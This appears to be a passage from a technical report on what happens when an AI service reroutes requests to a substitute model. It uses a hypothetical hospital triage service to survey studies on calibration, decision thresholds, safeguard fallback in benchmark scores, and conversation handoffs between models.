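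If the hospital's substitute model cannot supply the same kind of confidence figure as the validated model, the service should treat the confidence as missing and pass the message to a nurse. The service should apply the same rule to another kind of figure only if the hospital has tested that rule with the substitute's figures.

### How much models differ

Two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) asked eleven models to guess the age at which a person would die and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years, then calculated the true probability from US life tables. Ten of the models had accuracies between 53.0% and 54.5%, but their expected calibration errors ranged from 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3, which stated an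 average confidence of 80%. Overconfidence was worst on hard questions. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was under 10%. If a service reroutes mainly difficult requests, calibration is therefore likely to be worse than an average test suggests.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but the differences persist in newer ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, far above the 0.188 expected from random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. Rerouting requests from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Flash-Lite to save money would therefore replace one of the two best-scoring models with the worst. Part of the gap reflects accuracy, which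 also affects the Brier score. Configuration also mattered, with GPT-5 scoring 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting and 0.141 at the low one.

Ibrahim and Zaki's September 2026 comparison also included Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. Its median ECE over 15 text-labelling tasks was 0.157. Based on their stated confidence, 16 of the 19 language models had a higher median ECE, while three Claude models had a lower one, the lowest being 0.066. Calibration on a single task can be much worse than the median. When Jev rated empathy in conversations between peers, only 38% of its answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct, about the same as always choosing the most common label.

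Inexpensive models, which companies often choose as backups, can also be weak at ranking. On mathematics problems, *When Words Fall Short* (2026) measured AUROCs of 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.64 for GPT-5 mini and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### The hospital's cut-off during an outage

Suppose an outage of about 36 hours reroutes 500 of the hospital's messages, and the service keeps its cut-off of 0.9. All the numbers in this table are invented.

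| | Validated model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Messages filed unread | 300 | 400 |
| Share of filed messages that are urgent | 0.1% | 0.75% |
| Urgent messages filed, on average | 0.3 | 3 |
| Messages left for nurses | 200 | 100 |

The substitute files a third more messages unread than the validated model does, and each is 7.5 times as likely to be urgent, so ten times as many urgent messages go unread. At an average of 0.3 missed urgent messages per outage, about three outages in four would pass without one, but at an average of 3, only about one in 20 would. The nurses would notice only a lighter workload.

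If the substitute files the same 300 messages the validated model would have filed, plus 100 more, those 100 contain 2.7 urgent messages on average. That is close to the 3 expected in a random selection of 100, since 3% of all incoming messages are urgent.

This can happen even if the substitute is well calibrated. Of the messages it files, 99.25% are routine, so an average confidence of 0.99 on them would be almost exactly right. The hospital chose 0.9 because messages above that figure were 99.9% routine in its tests of the validated model, not because it was willing to accept one urgent message in every ten it filed.

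With a perfectly calibrated model, the hospital could derive the cut-off from costs instead. If p is the probability that a message is routine, filing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of missing an urgent message. The service should file the message only if this is less than the cost of having a nurse read it, so p must be above 1 − (cost of reading / cost of missing). *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only optimal threshold for a calibrated model, and shows that a constant bias in the model's confidence shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If one missed urgent message is as bad as 1,000 unnecessary readings, the threshold is 0.999. A substitute that is overconfident by 0.002 would in effect use 0.997, and the service would accept up to three times the intended risk on a message.

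### Cut-offs moved from one model to another

Talukder and Haque measured how far a threshold has to move when the model changes. They trained six small models on the same task and found the threshold at which each interrupted a conversation unnecessarily 2% of the time. The threshold was 0.205 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, 0.355 for a larger one, and between 0.64 and 0.725 for the other four. Using another model's threshold lowered accuracy (F1) by 28 points out of 100 in the worst case, which was the smallest Gemma.

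When a model returns only a label, its choices still imply a decision threshold. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, studied emergency triage with 576 written cases, of which 64 were emergencies. They asked each model separately for a recommendation and for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. The probabilities ranked the cases very well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, but the recommendations differed much more between models. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies but wrongly sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly built on GPT-5 mini, had caught only 48% of emergencies in an earlier study.

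Telling the models how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral generally shifted their recommendations in the right direction. Claude Fable 5's recommendations shifted less than they should have under the instruction, and those of GPT-5 mini with little reasoning hardly changed. The hospital therefore can't rely on the same prompt wording to make a substitute as cautious as the validated model.

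Models differ as much in when they hand a decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a prediction task and an estimate of how accurate the prediction was likely to be, then had each model choose whether to act or hand over the decision. GPT-5 mini handed over half its decisions when the estimated accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5 nano did so at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B handed over more than half at every accuracy level, according to the fitted trend. Neither family nor size predicted a model's threshold.

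AI graders with a fixed pass mark have the same problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All the models' marks correlated about equally well with human marks, at 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Replacing a model with a newer version from the same provider shifted the marks by up to 133 points. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that newer versions can be harsher or more lenient. GPT-5.5 scored research proposals more harshly than GPT-5.4, and the two disagreed at the cut-off in 33% of cases, while Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5.

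### Why a conformal guarantee lapses

Some services set their threshold by conformal prediction, a method with a mathematical guarantee. The service returns a set of labels instead of just one, and the set should include the correct label in, say, 90% of cases. The hospital could file messages whose set contains only "routine" and have nurses read the rest.

The hospital sets the threshold using n labelled messages that were not used to build the system. The model gives each message a score, which is higher when the true label fits worse. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the acceptable miss rate. With 100 messages and a miss rate of 10%, k is 91. For each new message, the prediction set contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold. The true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible positions among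 the 100 stored scores. The probability that it falls above the 91st, so that the set misses the true label, is therefore 10/101, or 9.9%.

This reasoning requires the new score to come from the same model as the stored scores, and the new message to be of the same kind as the messages behind them. If a substitute produces the score, it is no longer equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among the validated model's scores, so the miss rate is no longer guaranteed. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) replaced a Qwen2.5 model with a version a third of the size. When they kept a threshold based on the old model's scores, the miss rate was 16.4%, against a target of 10%. Resetting the threshold using the new model's scores on fresh questions brought the miss rate to 9.9% on average.

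Fresh calibration restores the guarantee, but the 9.9% is an average over many possible calibration sets, and the hospital has only one. With 100 calibration messages, Dubey and Huo could certify with 98.75% confidence only that the miss rate was below 17.5%. The hospital also has to choose its substitute before drawing the calibration messages, because using the same messages to choose among candidates would make the winner look better than it is.

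The guarantee also applies to all messages together. Only 3% of the hospital's messages are urgent, so a service that left "urgent" out of every set could still meet a 95% guarantee. The hospital would need to calibrate a separate threshold for "urgent" using only urgent messages.

### What the remedies can repair

The hospital can use old messages to choose a separate cut-off for each substitute in advance. In the invented example, raising the substitute's cut-off to 0.97 might reduce the filed messages to 200, of which 0.15% are urgent. The average number missed would return to 0.3, but nurses would read 300 messages instead of the usual 200. The software has to apply the cut-off for the model that actually answered. Measuring errors this rare takes thousands of test messages.

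No threshold helps if the substitute is most confident about the messages it gets wrong, or about equally confident about nearly all messages. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested services in which a small model scores students' work and passes doubtful cases to a large one. For Gemini Lite, whose confidence figures covered too narrow a range, no threshold brought the results close to the large model's. Four of the models that Michael and colleagues tested gave only rounded confidence figures, which also limits the choice of threshold because moving it within the gap between two neighbouring figures changes nothing.

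Recalibration adjusts the substitute's confidence scores and leaves the cut-off unchanged. The hospital compares the scores with the actual results on held-out messages and fits a correction, which might turn 0.95 into 0.90. The usual corrections never reverse the order of two messages, so a service with two labels and a single cut-off can get the same effect by moving the cut-off. Recalibration is more useful when several rules depend on the same score.

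Recalibration can correct graders that are too harsh or too lenient overall. In Sunkavalli's study, correcting the graders against human-marked essays cut the highest rate of wrongful fails from 56% to 10%, although the graders still disagreed about individual essays. *BenGER* (2026), which tested AI graders on German legal reasoning, also found that subtracting each grader's average offset largely restored the pass rates.

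Zhang and Yang show that if a new grader ranks the items differently, no conversion of its scores can recover the old order. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, and every correction they tried predicted its scores less accurately than no correction. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no conversion could separate them, even though it still wrote specific comments on each. Correction worked better for GPT-5.5, reducing the disagreement at the cut-off from 33% to 19%. Zhang and Yang suggest scoring a small fixed sample, about 200 calls in all, to find out which kind of change has occurred before using a new grader.

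A correction may also fail on messages unlike those used to fit it. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) found that 25 models lost 3.5 points of accuracy outside English, while their confidence fell by only 1.8 points. Fitting a separate correction to each language reduced the ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%, but the English correction made the models underconfident in the other languages. If safeguard fallback sends the hospital's substitute mostly messages about poisons and infections, the hospital has to recalibrate the substitute on messages of that kind.

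If nurses read every message while the substitute runs, its calibration doesn't affect which messages get read. In the 36-hour outage, nurses would read 300 extra messages, which would take ten hours at two minutes each. In a nineteen-day withdrawal like that of Fable 5, they would read about 3,800 extra messages, which would take 127 hours. Nurses also make mistakes, and urgent messages wait longer in a longer queue. The hospital can shorten that wait by using the substitute's confidence to put the likeliest urgent messages first, which requires good ranking but not good calibration. Having nurses read every message suits outages of a few hours or days. If rerouting lasts weeks or happens daily, the hospital needs a separately tested cut-off or enough nurses to do without one.

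## Differences in capability on rerouted requests

The number of errors a substitute makes depends on which requests it receives, whatever cut-off the hospital chooses. Rerouted requests are rarely a random sample of a benchmark's questions, so the substitute may do much better or worse on them than its average score suggests.

### A mixture of two scores

When a service reroutes some of its requests, its overall score is a weighted average:

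overall score = (1 − r) × V + r × S

Here r is the share of requests rerouted, V is the validated model's score on the requests it keeps, and S is the substitute's score on the requests it receives.

Suppose the hospital's assistant answers 10,000 questions a month, and the validated model gets 95% right on every topic. In the hospital's tests, the substitute gets 93% right overall but only 60% on questions about poisons and infections, which make up 5% of the total. The table compares a month with a 36-hour outage to a month in which safeguard fallback reroutes every question about poisons and infections.

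| | Outage | Safeguard fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Questions rerouted | 500 | 500 |
| Substitute's score on them | 93% | 60% |
| Wrong answers among them | 35 | 200 |
| Service's score for the month | 94.9% | 93.3% |

Both monthly scores are within two points of 95%, so the hospital would accept either if it allowed a two-point margin. But with safeguard fallback, two in five people who ask about a poison get a wrong answer.

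An outage reroutes nearly everything for a time, so the substitute's average on the hospital's ordinary questions is a fair estimate of S. The estimate may be slightly off if outages tend to happen at busy hours, when people ask different things. Safeguard fallback affects the same people repeatedly. A nurse on the poisons ward would get the 60% service every day, while most hospital staff would never notice it. A router that saves money instead passes on easy requests, so a cheap model can score better on those requests than its average would suggest.

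By the same formula, rerouting lowers the service's score by r × (W − S), where W is what the validated model would have scored on the rerouted requests. In safeguard fallback, the hospital usually can't measure W, because the classifier blocks the validated model on exactly those questions. It can measure S and compare it with the level its assurance case requires.

### What the classifiers select

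How often a classifier will block questions on a topic is hard to predict from the topic's difficulty or apparent danger. A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice MMLU questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 15 on high-school biology, 11 on virology, nine on college chemistry and eight on college medicine. They blocked none on philosophy, mathematics, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall block rate of 36% reflects the tester's choice of subjects and would be zero for a service that only answered econometrics questions.

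The opening request of a longer task may not be enough to predict whether the task will be blocked. When LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on biology tasks, most refusals on several of its benchmarks came after the model had started its analysis. In the median such case, the model had already run four commands, and in 40% of cases it had opened a type of data file common in biology. A hospital that wants to know which of its tasks will be rerouted therefore has to run them to the end with the real files attached.

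### Fable 5 with and without its substitute

Several organisations tested Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026 and had to decide how to handle blocked questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on an index of ten benchmarks, switched fallback on and counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score. Fallback occurred on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, compared with Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions. The combined score of 64.9 was the highest on the index.

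On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than seven points above Opus 4.8. That score includes the 9% of questions that classifiers rerouted to Opus 4.8. Since Opus 4.8 answered those questions in both tests, the lead must come almost entirely from the other 91%, where it was closer to eight points. A customer would therefore gain slightly more from Fable 5 than the published lead if the classifiers never blocked their questions, and nothing if they always did.

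Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also reports results with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, including 75.15% on the Vals Index, a composite of economically useful tasks, and 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives the scores with refusals counted as failures. The Vals Index score falls only slightly, from 75.14% (the article's figure) to 74.92%, but the GPQA Diamond score falls to 55.56%, and Fable 5 drops from second to 94th on that benchmark.

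The second GPQA score mainly reflects how often the classifiers blocked questions, rather than how much science Fable 5 knows. The 37.6-point difference between the two scores is the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a block. Only 6.8% of answers in the blended run were wrong, so between 38% and 44% of the questions must have gone to Opus 4.8. The substitute did well on these GPQA questions, answering at least 85% of them correctly.

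The substitutes did much worse in one of Vals AI's later tests. For *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the company ran the September model with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and published the number of tasks on which either had helped. These counts, combined with the two scores for each benchmark, give the success rate in each group.

| Benchmark | Tasks with fallback | Score with fallback | Score if those tasks count as failures | Success without fallback | Success with fallback |
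|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 211 of 244 (86%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 28 of 67 (42%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |

The blocked tasks on SRE Bench may have been harder, so the gap does not prove that the substitutes did worse than Fable 5.1 would have. Vals AI could check this by also running Opus on the 67 unblocked tasks. For a customer, the 16% is the relevant figure either way, because it is what the service delivers on the blocked tasks. The Vals Index again changed little, from 67.87% to 66.85%.

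### A discrepancy in Agents' Last Exam

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on long professional tasks, such as preparing financial workbooks or instructions for machine tools. On 152 public tasks, Fable 5 in Claude Code earned full marks on 22.0%, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8, also in Claude Code, and 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% on those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8.

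Solving the mixture formula, 22.8 × (1 − r) + 17.6 × r = 22.0, for the share of diverted tasks, r, gives 0.8 / 5.2, or about 15%. But the article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which would make the overall rate 21.0%. Rounding can't account for the difference, and the article doesn't explain it.

The likeliest explanation is that the overall rate was calculated differently from the other two. A rate of 22.0% on 152 tasks means 33.5 passes, and the half pass implies an average over repeated runs. Sun and colleagues did run some combinations of model and software more than once. The other two rates fit a single result per task. There is only one way to split 152 tasks into two groups, with a whole number of passes in each, that produces both 22.8% and 17.6%:

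- Fable 5 passed 23 of 101 tasks that it completed alone.
- It passed nine of 51 tasks with help from Opus 4.8.

On that split, the safeguards diverted 34% of the tasks, close to the reported 35%. The article's 23.8% pass rate for GPT-5.5 on the undiverted tasks also fits, as 24 passes out of 101. Combining the two groups gives 32 passes, or 21.1%, about a point below the published overall rate. The groups' pass rates are so similar that this one-point difference reduces the implied diverted share from 34% to 15%. The 35% is therefore probably right, and the 15% comes from combining results of two different calculations.

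The same counts suggest that Fable 5's advantage was mostly on undiverted tasks. Fable 5 passed 23 of those 101 tasks, while Opus 4.8 working alone passed about 16. On the 51 diverted tasks, the two models together passed nine and Opus 4.8 alone passed about eight. With so few tasks, chance could easily produce the gap between the 22.8% pass rate on undiverted tasks and the 17.6% rate on diverted ones, so these results can't show how much worse the service is on diverted tasks.

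### Publishing the fallback share

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) studied how coding agents cope with the security restrictions that companies impose on software. They ran 12 agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times at each of three restriction levels, for 801 trials per agent. They left fallback on for Fable 5 because an organisation would deploy it that way.

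Opus 4.8 answered at least one request in 27.6% of Fable 5's trials, and it answered 29.9% of all requests. It handled 12.9% of trials entirely, Fable 5 handled 72.4% entirely, and the remaining 14.7% mixed the two. Anthropic reported fallback in 20.9% of trials on this benchmark. Davidovich and colleagues extend Anthropic's practice of publishing the fallback share. They use a gateway to log which model served each request, and with every Fable 5 result they report both the share of trials with any fallback answer and the share of requests within each trial that the substitute served.

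Both figures are useful because a single diverted request in a trial of 100 counts as a whole trial in the first but as only 1% of that trial in the second. Shares from different testers are also hard to compare when they use different units. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback had produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens on its index. This figure is not directly comparable with June's 8%, which was a share of tasks.

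A fallback share doesn't measure how many requests went unanswered. In the protein-assembly task, Opus 4.8 was already handling every request in place of Fable 5 when it also refused, ending the trial. All the Claude models in the study refused that task. Five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI ran into refusals of this kind, and all 98 affected trials came from 16 of the 89 tasks. But OpenAI's filter sometimes stopped one attempt at a task and let an identical attempt proceed, so the mixture can change between runs even when the tasks and filter stay the same.

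Inspect, the testing software from UK AISI, automates much of this record-keeping. It logs the requested model, the model that answered, and how many requests the substitute served, including turns that sticky routing sends straight to it. It then adds up the fallbacks for each test question and can export the totals as a table column, so a tester can score questions with and without fallback separately.

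The fallback totals can mislead a tester because they include fallbacks by any other model involved in the question, such as one that marks the answers. A question can therefore be listed as having a fallback even though the tested model answered it alone. The full record separates the counts by requested model. When a substitute answers, the log shows that a switch occurred but not whether the cause was biology or cybersecurity, because Anthropic's API reports the topic that triggered a block only if the response ends in a refusal.

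The hospital could avoid this problem by first running its test questions with fallback off. That would identify the blocked questions and, in most cases, their topics. The hospital could then test the substitute separately on those questions. Inspect has a setting that marks a refusal as an error rather than an ordinary wrong answer. By default, the whole test stops at the first such error, so the hospital would also need to set Inspect to continue.

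### Scoring the model or the service

Testers disagree about whether a score should describe the model alone or the service that customers receive. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* calls the first a "pure" evaluation and the second a "practical" one.

The case for scoring the model alone is that a blended score includes another model's work and can change when the developer adjusts a filter, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic ran its tests of Fable 5's safety as an agent on Mythos 5, which has the same weights, so that the safeguards wouldn't obscure the model's own behaviour. Those results help people who track what AI can do or assess its dangers, but they describe a system the public can't use.

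Davidovich and colleagues argue for scoring the service because organisations deploy the model and its safeguards together. But the score depends on the tester's fallback settings, the benchmark's mix of topics and the date of the test. A business that has left fallback off in the API will not get the service that the blended score describes.

Excluding refused tasks from a comparison can change which model comes first. Tessl, a company that makes tools for AI coding, compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both completed. Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. Fable 5 had refused another 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 completed. If those counted as zeros, Fable 5's average would fall to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would lead unless it had done very badly on the 26. Tessl disclosed the exclusion and warned that the near-tie applies only to tasks Fable 5 did not refuse.

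Each method answers a different question.

| Treatment of blocked tasks | Question the score answers |
|---|---|
| Count the substitute's answers | What does a customer get with fallback on? |
| Count them as failures | What does a customer get with fallback off, if a refusal is useless? |
| Leave them out | How good is the model on requests it is allowed to answer? |
| Switch the safeguards off | What can the underlying model do? |

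If the hospital uses fallback, the first question is closest to what its assurance case needs, provided that the hospital tests with its own questions and settings. It still has to report results for the rerouted group separately, because a blended score can hide 200 wrong answers about poisons. If fallback is off, counting refusals as failures may be too harsh, because a blocked message in the hospital's sorting service goes to a nurse.

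### When the filter changes

A developer can change the mixture without changing either model. Mercor, an AI data company, retested Fable 5 after it returned in July 2026 with a new cybersecurity filter added by Anthropic. Its score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, fell by about ten points to 54.8%. Almost all the loss was in tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the success rate fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Scores on tasks connecting software systems fell only two points, and scores on a separate benchmark of office work barely changed. Mercor attributes the drop to the added safeguards, and a filter that mistakes fault-finding for hacking would produce this pattern. Fable 5 still scored 9.5 points higher than Opus 4.8. A company that used Fable 5 to diagnose faults would have seen performance fall much more than the overall score did.

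Filters also differ between models. Anthropic released Opus 5 with the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that it let Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code. A customer who switches between the two models therefore changes which requests fall back, even if the substitute for cybersecurity requests remains Opus 4.8.

A looser filter can improve the service while making the substitute look worse. Suppose the hospital's fallbacks drop from 500 questions a month to 75, the same 85% drop as in biology fallbacks across Anthropic's products after the August update. The filter now lets through everyday questions but still blocks specialised ones, which the substitute answers correctly only 40% of the time. Wrong answers on rerouted questions fall from 200 to 45 a month, and the service's overall score rises from 93.3% to 94.6%. But S drops from 60% to 40%, even though the substitute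 is the same.

The substitute can also change. Opus 5 is now the substitute for biology requests, and Snorkel AI, which publishes results for Agents' Last Exam, lists its pass rate as 32.2%, well above Fable 5's 22.0% in June. A customer still using Fable 5 might therefore get better answers to some rerouted requests than to those Fable 5 answers itself. The June results are a poor guide to whether this happens, and so is the 32.2% figure, because it averages over every profession in the benchmark.

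The hospital can reduce retesting by storing the substitute's scores by topic. If a new filter reroutes more questions about infections and fewer about poisons, the hospital can put each topic's new share into the mixture formula and reuse the old scores. This works only if the filter still selects the same kind of question within each topic. After a change like the August update, which separates everyday questions from specialised ones, the hospital has to test the substitute on a new sample of rerouted questions.

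## Taking over a conversation or task in progress

Even a new sample of rerouted questions tests the substitute only on complete, fresh requests. In service, it may also have to take over a conversation or task that the validated model began. The quality of its answers then depends on both models, because the substitute works from what the validated model wrote.

### What the substitute inherits

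Suppose the hospital's assistant can also change bookings. A patient writes that she can't come on Mondays and wants to keep the same doctor. The validated model promises her another day with the same doctor and uses a booking tool to move her appointment to Thursday. Then the model goes down, and the substitute gets her next message.

Language models keep no memory between requests, so the hospital's software normally sends the whole conversation every time. The substitute receives the patient's messages, the earlier answers, and the record of the tool call and its result. The usual format labels every earlier answer as the assistant's, whichever model wrote it. The substitute therefore takes over the earlier model's promise, style and any mistakes, usually without notice that they came from another model.

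An unfinished answer is harder to take over. According to *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a large model given another model's half-finished text will by default reply to it instead of continuing it. The paper describes a system in which a very small model writes the opening words of an answer. To keep the large model from replying to them, the system instructs it to complete the sentence first. If the opening was wrong, the large model adds one sentence of correction.

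Unfinished tool calls can also cause problems. A substitute that continues an interrupted Claude answer receives the answer's text but not its tool calls. Anthropic tells customers that when they send the next turn, they should delete any calls to their own tools made before the switch. If the hospital's software runs each call as soon as it arrives, the software may already have moved the appointment, and the substitute will have no record of the change.

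### Reasoning and history that don't reach the substitute

Many models reason in text before they answer. Claude's API returns this reasoning in separate blocks, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. Anthropic's documentation page *Preserved thinking* explains that each Claude model can read the blocks of only some other models. The API drops the blocks a model can't read without returning an error, and none of the permitted fallback models can read the reasoning of the model that refused. If the validated model chose Thursday because of a blood test but wrote only "Thursday" in its answer, the substitute may not work out why the day matters.

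Failover can lose a model's earlier reasoning even when the new host runs the same model. Reasoning from Fable 5.2, for example, works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so a hospital that moves from Anthropic's platform to Amazon Bedrock can lose it.

The substitute model also might not receive the earlier conversation. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, claim that ordinary gateways discard it when they fail over to another model. They wrote 150 conversations in which the user states a fact, such as that they like Thai food, then discusses other things and finally asks what the fact was. At the final question, they simulated a failure of GPT-4o mini and sent the request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude recalled the fact in 744 of 750 failovers (99.2%) when it received the full history, and in none when it received only the last message.

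The second result was inevitable, because Claude could not recall a fact it had not received. Pandey and Singh, who both work for the gateway vendor Metriqual, call sending only the last message the industry standard, but their own paper contradicts this. It reports that the gateway LiteLLM forwards the identical request to another provider and that Portkey, another gateway, retries with the same content. It also explains that a request in the usual format contains the full conversation, so an identical request would too. The new provider would receive only the last message if a service left the history with the first provider and sent only each new message, and the hospital should check whether its software does this.

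The 99.2% result suggests that a conversation history can survive translation between two providers' formats, though the models tested are old. The 750 failovers were five runs of the same 150 conversations, so they are closer to 150 independent cases, for which the 95% interval is about 96% to 99.9%. The test also measured recall of one stated fact, which is much easier than continuing a task.

Pandey and Singh accidentally found a more worrying problem when a fault in their test software mixed the histories of 100 simultaneous conversations. Recall fell to about 28%. A similar fault in a hospital gateway that keeps histories in a shared store could put one patient's details into another's conversation. Tests that run one conversation at a time would not reveal this fault.

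### Nine models and one switch

A substitute that receives the whole conversation may still answer differently because another model wrote part of it. In March 2026, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured this for every ordered pair of nine models from several developers. One model wrote all the answers except the last, and the other wrote the last. They used 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks:

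- **CoQA** asks a series of questions about a passage, here up to ten. The score is the overlap between the words of the last answer and those of a reference answer, from 0 to 1.
- **Multi-IF** has three turns, each of which adds instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required word. A conversation succeeds only if the model has satisfied all of them by the third turn.

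If A is the first model and B the second, the switch effect is

Δ(A→B) = score(A→B) − score(B→B)

where B→B means that B wrote the whole conversation. The effect was significant at the 95% level for 16 of the 72 switches on CoQA (22%) and 18 on Multi-IF (25%). Chance alone would produce about four on each.

Taking over another model's conversation changed scores by about −8 to +13 percentage points on Multi-IF and by up to about 4 points in either direction on CoQA. Of the 18 significant effects on Multi-IF, 16 were improvements. GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, gained 6 to 13 points when it continued from any other model's history. The largest loss was 7.6 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano.

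On CoQA, the second model still had the passage, so missing information can't explain the effects. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes stays consistent with the earlier answers, for example about whom "she" refers to, instead of checking the passage again.

Switching models partway through a conversation or task can affect scores even when both models are from the same family. On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano gained about 10 points when it took over from either of the two larger GPT-5 models. On CoQA, switches within the GPT-5 family changed scores by at most 1.3 points, and none of these effects was significant.

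Khraishi and colleagues also split each effect into parts:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε(A,B)

Here μ is the average effect over all switches. The prefix influence, α, is how much A's text tends to help or harm the models that follow it. The suffix susceptibility, β, is how much B tends to gain or lose from other models' text, and ε is the effect specific to the pair. The first three terms predicted about 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF for pairs not used to estimate them. Predictions for a particular pair can still be well off. For example, GPT-5-nano was predicted to gain 10.4 points on Multi-IF after Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it gained 6.1.

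Models' prefix influence correlated moderately between the two benchmarks (about 0.6), but their susceptibility correlated only weakly (about 0.2). A substitute that copes well with other models' text on one kind of task may therefore cope badly on another, so the hospital has to test substitutes on its own conversations.

### What the service loses

The switch effect compares a handoff with a conversation that the substitute wrote alone. This isolates the effect of the other model's text, but patients would otherwise have had the validated model throughout. For failover, the hospital also needs score(A→B) − score(A→A), where A is the validated model and B is the substitute. It can calculate this from the scores in the study's appendix.

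| Validated model → substitute | Benchmark | Validated model finishes | Substitute finishes | Study's switch effect | Change for the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini → GPT-5-nano | CoQA | 0.757 | 0.703 | +0.013 | −0.054 |
| GPT-5-mini → GPT-5-nano | Multi-IF | 0.434 | 0.429 | +0.096 | −0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → GPT-5-nano | Multi-IF | 0.465 | 0.465 | +0.131 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5-mini → Gemini 3 Flash | Multi-IF | 0.434 | 0.439 | −0.061 | +0.005 |

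On CoQA, GPT-5-nano did slightly better with GPT-5-mini's history than with its own, so its switch effect was positive. It still scored five points lower than GPT-5-mini would have. Even the largest gain in the study only brought GPT-5-nano level with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash, in contrast, scored six points lower with GPT-5-mini's history than with its own, but it was so much better at the task than GPT-5-mini that the switch didn't lower the service's score.

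These differences are rough, because each score is uncertain by about five to seven points either way and the appendix gives no intervals for this comparison. The substitute also wrote only one answer, and scores could drop further if it took over for longer.

### Longer tasks

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compares how well a model finishes its own work with how well other models take it over. GPT-5 began 739 invented tasks, which it and six other models then continued. With the full history, GPT-5 met every requirement on 53.0% of the tasks. Five of the other models were within five points of that, and GPT-5.4 did best with 57.9%. Kimi K2 did worst with 42.2%. When the models received only the most recent part of the history, their pass rates fell by 11 to 23 points. A gateway that shortens long conversations to fit a substitute could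 cause a similar loss.

In some tasks, GPT-5 had already updated an order's delivery address. In 114 continuations where the handoff message explicitly recorded this update, two models each repeated it once. At the hospital, a repeated action could create a second appointment or prescription request, so the booking system should reject duplicates whatever the model does.

Coding agents show larger effects. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched models partway through repairs to real software, from a stronger model to a cheaper one or the other way round. In one version, the second model received the full record of the first model's work; in another, only the edited files. The table shows the percentage of repairs that succeeded. The scores for a model working alone differ between rows because each row covers only tasks unfinished at the switch.

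| First model → second model | First model alone | Handoff with full record | Handoff with files only | Second model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 → Haiku 4.5 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 60.9 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.8 | 81.0 | 75.4 | 63.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.7 | 69.2 | 72.4 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 | 83.7 |

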